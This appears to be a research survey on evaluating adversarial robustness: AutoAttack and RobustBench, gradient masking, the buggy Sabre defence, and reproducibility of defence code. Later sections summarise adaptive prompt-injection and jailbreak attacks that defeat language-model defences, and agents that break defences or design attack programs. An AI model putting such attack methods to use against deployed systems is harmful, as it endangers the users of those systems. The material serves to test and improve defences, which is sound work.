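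In Croce and Hein's tests, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Over 43 models, average robust accuracy under the fixed-step version of PGD that was most often the strongest was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. APGD, which adapts its step size, lowered those averages to 54.00% and 48.53%.

The formula needs at least three classes because it uses the third-largest score. With only two classes, using the second-largest score instead makes the numerator and denominator equal in size, so the loss is −1 for every correctly classified image and +1 for every misclassified one, and its gradient is zero. Any other loss that stays unchanged when the scores are shifted or rescaled has the same problem. With two scores, a loss unchanged by shifts can depend only on their difference, and if it is also unchanged by rescaling, it can depend only on the sign of that difference.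 It is then flat on either side of the boundary, so an attack has no gradient to follow.

The targeted version, which AutoAttack uses, needs a fourth score:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

where z_t is the score of the target class. The standard code therefore cannot run unchanged on a classifier whose only outputs are "animal" and "vehicle", or on one that separates the three kingdoms of iNaturalist-H. A researcher could leave this attack out, but that would weaken the test. Replacing the loss with the plain difference between two scores would work for two classes, but an extreme rescaling could again mask the gradients. Either way, the result would no longer be comparable with standard AutoAttack scores.

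Running AutoAttack on the original ten-class model and then grouping the model's answers could also, like untargeted PGD, greatly overstate coarse robust accuracy. AutoAttack stops working on an image as soon as it finds any error, even one within the correct coarse class.

### The first large re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The median fall, calculated from their full results, was 3.9 percentage points. The score fell by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. Five of those 13 models had less than 1% robust accuracy left.

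The lower scores also changed the ranking. Among the CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the highest robust accuracy reported in an original paper was 68.7%. AutoAttack lowered it to 36.45%, below the older model from Mądry and colleagues, which scored 44.04%. The one model whose score did not fall had already undergone an unusually compute-intensive evaluation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of that result.

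Some of the differences may have other causes. Croce and Hein retrained three of the models from released code because they did not have the original weights. One of these had the largest fall, from 64.25% to 0%, which retraining could partly explain. The largest fall for a model with its original weights was 40.0 points. Some papers had tested only a subset of the images. Several developers did not reply or could not supply a model or code, so nobody knows how their defences would have done.

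Croce and Hein also tested randomised defences, whose output can change between runs. For these they averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB, because its altered images lie so close to the boundary that a small random change can return them to the correct class. Robust accuracy fell in all nine cases, and by more than 10 points in seven.

AutoAttack scores are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, and certified models offer a partial check on how tight those bounds are. RobustBench includes a CIFAR-10 model with 32.24% provable robust accuracy and an AutoAttack score of 32.64%, so the true figure lies within that 0.4-point gap. For an MNIST model, the corresponding figures are 93.32% and 93.96%. These results are reassuring, but the training that makes a model easy to certify may also make it easy to attack.

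### How RobustBench admits and scores models

Croce and colleagues set up leaderboards for fixed threat models in which the attacker knows the whole model. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the budget is 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 under the ℓ2 norm, which measures a change as a straight-line distance. For ImageNet, it is 4/255 under the ℓ∞ norm, and the test uses a fixed sample of 5,000 images with public identifiers. Separate leaderboards report average accuracy under common corruptions, such as those that can arise naturally in photographs, with no attacker involved.

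Three restrictions keep out models that AutoAttack cannot test reliably:

1. The model must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to the image. This excludes some defences that round the input to a few fixed values.
2. It must give the same output every time for the same image, which excludes randomised defences.
3. It must not run an optimisation procedure while classifying, because computing gradients through one is very difficult or expensive.

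Developers must also have a public paper and share the model's weights, at least with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. An entry without weights can appear temporarily, marked as unverified. The results vary little between runs. When Croce and colleagues repeated the evaluation of four models with four random seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.018 points. One of the CIFAR-10 evaluations took 11.8 hours on a single graphics processor.

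AutoAttack now also warns that its result may be unreliable when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. The idea came from the k-winners-take-all model, on which Square Attack did over 10 points better than the gradient-based attacks. An attack with full knowledge of the model should do at least as well as one that uses only its outputs, so this gap suggested masked gradients. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts lowered the model's robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

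Besides the ranking, the project offers the Model Zoo, a collection of trained models that users can load with two lines of code. In the 2021 version of the paper, it held more than 80 models, but only 39 of the 63 on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, because the maintainers needed each developer's permission to add a model. Outsiders can rerun the attack on the models in the collection, but they must trust the published score for entries whose weights only the maintainers have.

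The collection also helps people who design attacks. Papers on new attacks used to report results on the same two or three well-known models. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, the best attack led the second-best by only 0.03 points. A difference that small is weak evidence of which attack is better, and designers may have tuned their attacks to that one model.

### How adaptive attacks change the ranking

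In April 2026 the main CIFAR-10 table at RobustBench had 99 rows, including one undefended model. The top entry, from 2024, had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, while the top entry on CIFAR-100 had 42.66%. No CIFAR-10 entry was dated later than 2024, which could mean that newer defences did no better or that their developers stopped submitting them.

The table has one column for the AutoAttack result and another for the lowest robust accuracy any attack has found, which determines the ranking. The two differ for 16 entries. For 12 of these, the gap is below 0.4 points and in most cases comes from a slightly stronger general-purpose attack. The other four have gaps of 2 to 11 points. One is the k-winners-take-all model, and the other three add a component to an existing robust model, as does an entry on the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100.

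| Added component and dataset | Original model, AutoAttack | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, a second CIFAR-10 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 leader | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the component seems to improve robustness against AutoAttack, but a different attack lowers the score below the original model's. For MeanSparse, this second attack was APGD with a smooth approximation in place of the component that obstructs gradients. For the neural ODE block, it reused altered images made for the original model. The CIFAR-10 flag detects only failures that Square Attack exposes, so it caught the neural ODE entry but missed both MeanSparse entries.

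These cases support the view of Carlini and colleagues that testing a defence requires attacks designed for it. They do not show that the developers tuned their defences to AutoAttack, since a component can obstruct gradients without anyone intending it. For the other 83 rows, equal figures in the two columns may mean that other attacks did no better or that nobody has tried one. An unusual defence that attracts further attacks can therefore drop below a model that nobody has tested beyond AutoAttack.

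### What the ranking shows about progress

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 65.87% in late 2020 to 73.71% in 2024. This is real progress in one sense, because AutoAttack and the threat model stayed the same. But a leaderboard is observational evidence. Developers choose the method, network size, training data and amount of tuning together, so comparing two rows rarely shows which of these made the difference. A few groups of entries come close to a controlled comparison:

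| What changes | What stays the same | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network size, from a ResNet-18 variant to WideResNet-106-16 | Paper and 1 million synthetic images | 56.66% to 64.58% |
| Extra real images | Paper and network (WideResNet-70-16) | 57.14% to 65.87% |
| Method, 2018 to 2022 | Network (WideResNet-34-10), no added images | 44.04% to 58.04% |
| Method, 2023 to 2024 | Network (WideResNet-28-10) and 20 million synthetic images | 67.31% to 67.73% |

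The two numbers in a network's name give its depth and width. A larger network or extra images can raise the score by about eight points, as much as the leading score has risen since 2020. Better methods also helped, especially early on. With WideResNet-34-10 and no added images, the best score had reached 56.17% by 2020 and 58.04% in 2022, and no later entry has exceeded that. Since 2022, the leading entries have used larger networks or huge numbers of synthetic images, so the recent rise in the leading score probably comes more from scale than from better training methods alone. These comparisons don't account for differences in training time and tuning.

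The leaderboard marks entries that use extra data, often images from the since-withdrawn Tiny Images collection, but the mark applies only to real images. The leading model used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and is still listed as using no extra data. A reader who filters out marked entries would therefore compare it with models trained only on the original 50,000 images.

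Small differences in score deserve little weight. The gain from 67.31% to 67.73% amounts to 42 of the 10,000 test images. Scores barely change when the attack is rerun with different random seeds, but this does not show how much they would change with a retrained model or a new test set. Developers also choose which version to submit after many experiments, and repeated selection on the same test images can favour lucky results.

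The ranking gives little indication of how much ordinary accuracy models lose by being made robust. *VanillaBench* criticises RobustBench for having no undefended models as baselines. This is slightly overstated, because the CIFAR-10 table has one, with 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, although the CIFAR-100 table has none. The leading CIFAR-10 model has 93.68% ordinary accuracy, 1.1 points lower, but it is much larger than the undefended model and was also trained on 300 million synthetic images. The gap could be wider if the undefended model were of similar size and trained on the same data. *VanillaBench* finds that newer models have come closer to undefended ones but that a substantial gap remains, especially on CIFAR-100.

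### Standard and adaptive evaluation

RobustBench's maintainers first justified a standard attack on practical grounds, writing in the questions and answers on an early version of the site that adaptive evaluations were valuable but very time-consuming and impossible to standardise. An earlier project, RobustML, relied entirely on evaluations submitted by other researchers, and Croce and colleagues report that it received too few to stay representative. A standard attack guarantees every model at least one serious test without depending on such submissions.

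Croce and colleagues later moved towards combining the two approaches. They thank the reviewers of the 2021 paper for making its discussion of them more balanced, and the RobustBench project's code page now describes them as complementary. The page invites adaptive attacks to stop new defences from adapting too closely to AutoAttack. Croce and Hein had likewise proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, without claiming it was the strongest possible attack. On that reading, a low AutoAttack score is enough to reject a claim of robustness, but defences that score well need further testing.

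Other groups have tried to build a stronger standard attack. Liu and colleagues tested their Adaptive Auto Attack on nearly 50 defence models and report lower robust accuracy than existing methods in every case, with a tenth of the iterations on average. It stops attacking images that seem too hard and uses the iterations on others. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces the manual choice of four attacks with an automatic search for a good combination of AutoAttack's components. Croce and colleagues promised to switch to a new attack if, without tuning, it consistently did better with similar computation, but the April 2026 table still used AutoAttack.

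A stronger general attack might not change the top of the leaderboard much. On CIFAR-100, an attack called MALT lowered the leader's score by 0.01 points, while the adaptive attack on the MeanSparse entry lowered that entry's score by 2.53 points. For conventional adversarially trained models, AutoAttack may already be close to the best that current attacks can achieve. The larger errors on the leaderboard come from unusual components, and an attack designed around such a component helps more than a slightly better general search.

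### Excluded defences and narrow threat models

The three restrictions exclude whole lines of research, including randomised defences and many that clean up an image before classifying it. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this could discourage work in those areas. They reply that such defences often only make gradient-based attacks harder, and that no standard test works reliably across them. They say they will relax the rules when one does.

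Later evidence partly supports them. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises work by Kassis and colleagues on defences that use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove an attacker's changes. The apparent robustness of these defences collapsed once the researchers correctly computed the gradients and sampled the randomness. A leaderboard that had accepted the original figures would have misled its readers. But the rule also excludes randomised methods with mathematical guarantees, which the maintainers exempt from their criticism.

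Another objection is that testing small changes to small images is a poor guide to real attacks. Croce and colleagues agree that robustness to small changes is necessary but not sufficient, and that a good score does not make a model safe to deploy. They argue that the threat model is realistic where an attacker can submit a digital file directly, as with ad blockers and copyright detection, but less so for attacks on physical objects.

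They also used the Model Zoo to check whether the scores hold for other images. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher ordinary and robust accuracy on corrupted images, on a newly collected test set and on pictures from another source. This suggests that the scores don't reflect only quirks of the original test images, but all the new pictures belong to the same ten classes, and the attack used the same kind of budget.

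Results are much worse when the attacker can choose the type of change. Talluri describes an experiment in which Dai and colleagues combined 16 models, nine types of attack and 20 strengths, and found worst-case robustness below random guessing. Talluri's preprint is a second-hand account by a single independent researcher, so it is more useful for locating the experiment than as evidence of the result. The experiment also differs from RobustBench, where Croce and colleagues test each model under the threat model its developers trained for. They list departures from this rule among the faults of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC. The rule is fair to developers, but the worst case over many attacks is closer to what someone deploying the model needs to know.

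Even within the budget, a changed prediction is an error only if the picture still shows its original class. Croce and colleagues take their values of ε from earlier researchers, who chose values meant to leave the true class unchanged. If that assumption failed for 5% of the images, a classifier that always agreed with careful human viewers could score only about 95%, and a higher score would mean keeping labels that people would reject. Part of the gap between the current 73.71% and 100% might then be impossible to close. To measure that part, researchers would have to show people the altered images that fool the best models, without the originals, and ask what they see.

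## Attempts to rerun published defences from released code

RobustBench can test a model because its developers have supplied weights that load and run. Most published defences are not on any leaderboard, so anyone who wants to check one has to start from the code its developers released. They have to get that code running, then attack the defence with a method that suits it and see whether the published robust accuracy holds.

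### Whether the code runs

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, needed many working image defences to test whether language-model agents could break them. An agent here is a language model that can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. To find the defences, they downloaded almost every paper uploaded in ten years to arXiv, the main public archive of research papers, and narrowed the list in stages:

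| Papers that remained | Number | How they selected them |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 612,495 | Automatic download |
| Possibly about adversarial machine learning | Just over 10,000 | A simple text classifier |
| Possibly about a defence | 1,652 | GPT-4o, with many false positives tolerated |
| Diverse defences with public code | 211 | A search for code links, then reading by hand |
| Defences they could run | 46 | A few hours of manual work on each |

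The 46 papers correspond to 40 code repositories and 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defences and other researchers have reimplemented some of those defences. The published list names two papers twice (a nearest-neighbour defence from 2019 and a label-smoothing defence from 2020), so it contains 44 different papers.

The code ran for 46 of the 211 papers, or 22%, but the rate for the whole field may differ because the papers are not a random sample. Carlini and colleagues chose defences that differed from one another and kept only one or a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training. Those variants mostly produce ordinary networks, which are probably easier to run than unusual designs, so a random sample of defences with code might have had a higher success rate. But the 211 already exclude papers without a link to code, and counting those as failures would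 lower the rate.

The rate also depends on how hard people try. A few hours per defence is a reasonable limit for a project of this size, but someone who cared about one defence might spend a week on it. Carlini and colleagues thank many of the developers for helping them implement the defences correctly, so the released code alone may not have been enough for some of the 46.

A defence can run without reproducing its published result. In the benchmark's results, the copy of a defence called DISCO classifies only 8.9% of unaltered images correctly, which suggests the copy was not working properly.

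Most of the failures came from outdated libraries, missing instructions for training a model, or missing lists of required software. Carlini and colleagues say they are not claiming errors in the papers whose code they could not run. But when nobody can run a defence, its robustness claim goes untested and its published figure stands, which favours its developers.

### How long the tools stay maintained

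Defence code usually relies on shared software, which also goes out of date. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 robustness-testing tools hosted on GitHub. On 21 January 2026, they counted 5 as active, 22 as inactive and 1 as archived. The active tools were the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), SecML-Malware, SecML-Torch, ASTRA-RL and LLMart.

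Owotogbe and colleagues classify a tool as active if someone committed a change to its main branch in the previous 180 days, inactive if nobody did, and archived if its owner has made the code read-only. The rule is easy to repeat because it needs only two dates and the archive label, but it measures recent work on the code, not whether the code runs. They point out that an inactive tool may be finished and stable, or that its developers may be working outside the main branch.

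AutoAttack counts as inactive because its last change dates from 2023, yet RobustBench was still using it in April 2026. A lack of changes is partly an advantage for a standard attack, because old and new scores come from the same program. But the libraries it depends on keep changing, so it may eventually fail to install or, worse, still run but behave differently.

A tool's popularity doesn't reliably show whether it is maintained. CleverHans has 6,402 GitHub stars (public bookmarks), the most of any tool in the survey, but it was last changed in 2023. The survey includes five of the six libraries that Cinà and colleagues compared in AttackBench, and of those five only ART was active.

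Owotogbe and colleagues estimated a median of 40.63 months from a tool's first change to inactivity. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which accounts for tools that are still active, and excluded the archived tool. Elsewhere, the paper gives a median of 34.7 months without explaining the difference. The gap of 5.9 months is almost exactly 180 days, so the lower figure probably counts up to the last change and the higher one up to the end of the 180-day wait. If so, a typical tool receives its last change a little under three years after its first.

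Owotogbe and colleagues excluded repositories that only accompany one paper, so their survey does not show how well the code for individual defences lasts. Those repositories probably do worse, since their developers have less reason to update them after publication. The survey also favoured popular tools, because its main search covered at most the ten most-starred results for each term. Its advice to record the exact tool version, library versions and test settings applies to both tools and single-paper code. With that record and a saved copy of the software, a later reader can often rerun an inactive tool.

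### How one line changed the Sabre result

A defence's published score can be wrong even if rerunning the code reproduces it. In 2024, Diallo and Patras presented Sabre, a defence that filters and reconstructs an image before classification, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) and a longer paper, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), describe Carlini's examination of the released code.

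Carlini writes that the Sabre paper made mathematically impossible claims and that its own published figures showed the evaluation had gone wrong. A general example shows how a robustness score can be impossible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same plain grey. A deterministic classifier must then give the same answer for all of them, so its accuracy on a test set with ten equally common classes can be at most 10%. A higher reported robust accuracy at that budget means the attack missed adversarial examples that must exist.

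Other warning signs are less conclusive but can also appear in a paper's own results. Athalye and colleagues' list includes random sampling that finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none, and an attack whose success does not rise with a larger budget. Both suggest that the attack is following misleading gradients. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* found clear signs of gradient masking in the evaluation of Sabre.

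These signs show that an attack failed, but not whether the cause was poor attack settings, a defence that obstructs gradients by design, or a bug in the program. Sabre's code revealed a bug in the original evaluation, and fixing a single line reduced the defence's robust accuracy to 0%.

After Carlini reported the bug, the developers changed the defence and added a component that their paper had not described. This version had a second bug, and changing one more line lowered robust accuracy below the baseline. The first version of the critique went online on 6 May 2024. The developers then changed the defence again, and disabling one line of code during the attack brought robust accuracy back to 0%.

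The developers do not appear to have published a separate rebuttal, so the public record consists of the successive versions of their code and the critic's account, which includes their reply. Relying so heavily on the critic is less of a problem here than it would be in a dispute about opinions, because anyone with the repository can change the line and run the test.

The name "Sabre" now refers to several different programs. The AutoAdvExBench collection contains three of them, which its developers attacked with six set-ups of language-model agents:

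| Version in AutoAdvExBench | Accuracy before any attack | Lowest accuracy an agent reached |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8% | 3.1% |
| V2 | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| V3 | 87.9% | 18.6% |

The result for the original version supports the critique but isn't independent evidence, because Carlini worked on both studies and his published attack may have been in the training data of the agent's language model. The agents barely lowered the accuracy of V2. If the labels follow the order of the revisions, V2 is the version with the second bug, and Carlini broke that version by changing one line, so the agents' failure is not good evidence that V2 is robust.

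Without the code, a careful reader could have doubted the published accuracy but could not have found the bug or the component that the developers added later. Citing the paper also doesn't identify which version of the defence someone tested, so a robustness score for Sabre needs to include the exact version of the code.

One case cannot show how common such bugs are, and the record of known errors is biased against developers who release their code. A similar error in a defence without public code would be much harder to find, and the defence's published score would probably go uncorrected. The number of known errors is therefore a poor measure of whether people who release code do worse research than those who don't.

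### What the larger re-evaluations counted

The Sabre developers' evaluation had a bug. In most of the well-known earlier cases, the developers' attacks were too weak for the defence, and a critic replaced them with adaptive attacks or, in AutoAttack's re-evaluations, with a stronger fixed set. The best-known adaptive re-evaluations are *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye and colleagues, and the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues. A review of image defences in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also includes a study in which Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and evaded all of them.

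| Study | Defences examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner (2017) | 10 detection methods | Evaded all 10 |
| Athalye and colleagues (2018) | 9 from one conference | Defeated 6 completely and 1 partially |
| Tramèr and colleagues (2020) | 13 from three conferences | Circumvented all 13 |

The rows add up to 30 failures among 32 defences, but this total is not an estimate of the field's failure rate. Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrate diverse strategies, and researchers doing this kind of study have little reason to include a defence they expect to hold. The 2018 study is closer to a census because it covers the papers at one conference that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, except for two with mathematical proofs. Its result of seven failures out of nine therefore fairly describes that conference in that year.

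Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven defences, and to 5% and 9% for two others. The seventh, which was only partially broken, still had 55% on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues argue that the principle behind it gives no robustness, but imperfections in the defence made the theoretically best attack fail in practice. The two defences that did not rely on masked gradients both used adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy, and the other kept 15% against perturbations limited to about half the size.

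Later papers are less exact about these results. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that the 2018 study circumvented all seven but doesn't mention that one case was partial, and AutoAdvExBench puts the number of broken defences at eight. The differences are small, but the original results are the better source for how a particular defence did.

Athalye and colleagues released their own reimplementations of the defences along with their attacks. Four implementations in AutoAdvExBench carry the name of their repository and appear to come from it. If so, their code has kept several old defences available for testing even though much of the original code no longer runs.

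The defences that have best withstood testing still have serious drawbacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that adversarial training remains robust in tests but scales poorly with model size, does not transfer between threat models and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. As of May 2026, it finds no defence that combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness to the attacks that matter for deployed systems.

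### Fixed and adaptive attacks on language models

Language-model defences can also be much weaker than their published results suggest. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported rates were near zero for the majority.

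It is harder to say how much of such a gap comes from adaptation. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent retrieves while working for someone else. On one model, the highest attack success rate against each defence, averaged across defences, was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks. On a second model, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

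The two rates come from different test cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on 40, because adaptive attacks take much more computation. They chose these 40 separately for each model and describe them as a vulnerable subset. Suppose a fixed attack succeeds in 84 of 420 cases, or 20%. If a vulnerable subset of 40 includes 16 of those successes, the same attack's success rate doubles to 40% on the subset without any adaptation.

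Part of the 20.1-point gap could therefore come from easier cases. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases and reporting those rates separately would remove this problem with little extra work. The sample is also so small that each success changes a defence's rate by 2.5 points, and a rate near 42% has a standard error of about 8 points. Averaging over several defences reduces the noise, but by less than if each defence had been tested on different cases.

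The gap is still unlikely to come only from the sample, since Nasr and colleagues found much larger differences in the same direction. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks had success rates as high as 50% against adaptive attacks. Choosing a defence by its score against fixed attacks could therefore favour the wrong one.

He and colleagues also propose their own defence, RETA. Six adaptive attacks had average success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% against it on the two models, which match 7 and 9 successes in 240 attempts (six attacks on 40 cases each). This is a good result against those attacks, but it comes from RETA's designers, and the history of image defences is a strong reason to wait for someone else to attack it.

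### Agents that break defences from released code

Adaptive attacks take skilled people a lot of time, which limits how many defences anyone re-examines. If agents could do the work, researchers could test every defence soon after its code came out. AutoAdvExBench measures how close agents are to doing this work. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images and has to return altered versions within a perturbation budget. The agent succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its original accuracy, so scoring needs no judge.

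Besides the 51 real implementations, the benchmark has 24 simplified ones from a Google course on evaluating robustness. These are also based on defences from the literature, but the course's developers rewrote them to be easy to analyse. The agents did much better on them:

| Language model behind the agent | Simplified implementations | Real implementations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% (18 of 24) | 13% |
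| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% (13 of 24) | 21% (11 of 51) |

The paper is inconsistent about the 13%. Its text gives 6 of 51 (12%), while a graph caption gives 9 of 51 (18%). The breakdown by stage supports the lower count. With either count, the model that did better on the simplified set of teaching examples did worse on the real set, so results on the teaching examples did not predict which agent would be more useful in practice.

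Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap between the two sets to the difficulty of real research code, and the stages at which the agents failed partly support this explanation. An agent first has to turn the defence into a function that takes an image and returns class probabilities. It then has to obtain gradients, try the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, and finally run a multi-step attack. The table shows how many of the 51 real implementations each agent got through each stage.

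| Stage completed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Working function | 15 | 31 |
| Gradients | 12 | 22 |
| One-step attack | 8 | 13 |
| Many-step attack | 6 | 11 |

Half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40 failures came at the first stage, before robustness was tested. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate would be 11 of 35, or 31%. Old code can therefore keep both agents and people from breaking weak defences.

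The two sets contain different defences, so messy code is only part of the explanation. The real set includes several adversarially trained models that may be too robust to break under the benchmark's rule. For example, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier from about 87% to 44.04%, slightly more than half the original figure, so it would not have broken the classifier under this rule. A perfect agent would therefore score below 100% on the real set, and nobody knows how far below. To isolate the effect of messy code, researchers would have to give agents the original and simplified versions of the same defences.

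In AutoAdvExBench, agents that obtained misleading gradients never correctly identified how to fix them. Working out that fix is the core of an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues had argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since each defence needs careful, specific work and no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. The AutoAdvExBench results were consistent with this view at the time.

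These results are a weak guide to what agents can do now, because the models are from 2024 and early 2025 and coding agents have improved greatly since then. The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so a larger budget might have helped even then. Contamination could inflate the scores, because critics have published attacks on some of these defences. Carlini and colleagues found that giving an agent the earlier attack paper did not help much, but a more capable agent could make better use of it.

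The closest result from 2026 is *Claudini*, in which agents design attacks on language models. The agents repeatedly changed an attack program and measured whether it improved. The resulting attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods on jailbreak and prompt injection tests, and they also worked on other models and tasks. *Claudini* presents this as a step towards fully automated adaptive testing of defences.

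The two studies test different skills. In *Claudini*, the agents had a clear score to improve, while in AutoAdvExBench they first had to get someone else's code working and find out why an attack on it failed. *Claudini* therefore shows that agents can improve attack methods, but not that they can reliably re-evaluate a published defence from its repository. Its result still weakens the argument of Tramèr and colleagues, who had fixed attack programs in mind. An agent that rewrites its attack after each failure could do some of the defence-specific work they expected to require a person.

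## Theory and measurements of how public test sets lose value

Defences and attacks change from year to year, but researchers often keep testing them on the same images and requests. A public test set can lose value through three processes:

- Developers choose between models by their test scores, so the winner's score is partly luck with these particular items.
- Developers train on test material, knowingly or not, so the items are no longer new to the model.
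- Developers tune a defence to a known attack or judge, so the score improves more than robustness does.

New test items can reveal whether a defence was trained on test material or chosen for a lucky score, but not whether it was tuned to an attack. A defence that obstructs an attack on the old images will usually obstruct it on new ones too.

### A bound for models fixed in advance

Suppose a model's true accuracy over all the cases it might face is p, and its measured accuracy on n randomly drawn test items is p̂. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the two differ by more than a gap g:

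P(|p̂ − p| > g) ≤ 2 · exp(−2g²n)

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, apply this to k models that nobody chose or changed using the test items. The chance that at least one of the k measurements is off by more than g is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2k · exp(−2g²n). Setting this sum equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for g gives

g = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured rate then lies within g of its true value. The table gives g in percentage points for δ = 0.05.

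| Test items | 1 model | 120 models | 1 million models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (as in JailbreakBench) | 13.6 | 20.6 | 29.6 |
| 2,000 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 (as in CIFAR-10) | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

The number of models enters the error bound only through a logarithm, so testing many models widens the bound only slightly. The number of requests matters far more. With 120 models and 100 requests, a measured attack success rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 61%.

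The bound covers all k models at once, so it also covers the one with the best score. That score will still tend to be higher than the model's true accuracy. If 100 models all have a true accuracy of 60% and make independent errors, the best of them will score about 61.2% on average on 10,000 items, but about 72% on 100 items.

For robust accuracy, the bound applies to accuracy under one fixed attack and doesn't account for adversarial examples that the attack misses. It also assumes random sampling. Researchers selected the requests in HarmBench and JailbreakBench by hand, so the bound is only a rough guide to how results would change with other requests.

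The difference between two models can be estimated more precisely than either score, because similar models tend to fail on the same items. Blum and Hardt therefore compare submissions item by item. Two RobustBench entries, for example, scored 67.31% and 67.73%, a difference of 42 images out of 10,000. If the models had different outcomes on 1,000 of those images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.32 points, and the gain of 0.42 points would be only 1.3 standard errors.

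### How feedback breaks the bound

Developers usually look at a test score, change the model and test again. The later model then depends on the test items, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it.

Blum and Hardt show how a competitor who knows nothing about the task can raise their leaderboard score. The leaderboard has hidden yes-or-no labels, and the competitor submits lists of random guesses. About half of the lists score slightly above 50% by luck. The competitor keeps those and takes their majority answer for each item.

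Suppose there are 4,000 hidden labels and 500 random lists. Each list that the competitor keeps is right on about 50.6% of the items. A majority vote over about 250 such lists combines these small advantages and scores about 58%, by a normal approximation. On new items it would score 50%, so the error is about 8 points. The bound for 501 models fixed in advance allows an error of only 3.5 points.

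Blum and Hardt ran this attack with 4,000 labels on a copy of the scoring system used by Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The leaderboard score soon became badly inflated, but the final submission did no better than chance on 8,000 labels that the leaderboard didn't use. In general, the inflation can grow with √(k/n), compared with √((ln k)/n) for models fixed in advance.

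### The Ladder

Their remedy, the Ladder, limits how much a competitor can learn from each submission. If a new score beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, the Ladder shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of one point and a previous best of 60%, the Ladder reports 60% for a submission that scores 60.6% and 61% for one that scores 61.4%.

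With a one-point margin, the displayed score can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions the competitor makes. This keeps the number of possible feedback histories small. Each history leads to a fixed sequence of models, so Blum and Hardt add up the chances of error over every model in every history, as in the simple bound. The resulting error is on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with the number of submissions.

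The guarantee covers only the best score so far. That restriction matters because, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can give accurate scores for many more than n² adaptively chosen models. The guarantee is also loose. For 120 submissions and 10,000 items, their theorem allows an error of about 15 points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin. In practice the Ladder does much better, and in their simulated attack its error was about what random variation alone would produce.

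They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. Only a few of the top ten changed places, and the differences between the two rankings were not statistically significant. Since the original competition showed little overfitting, this indicates that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but not how much it helps when overfitting is a problem.

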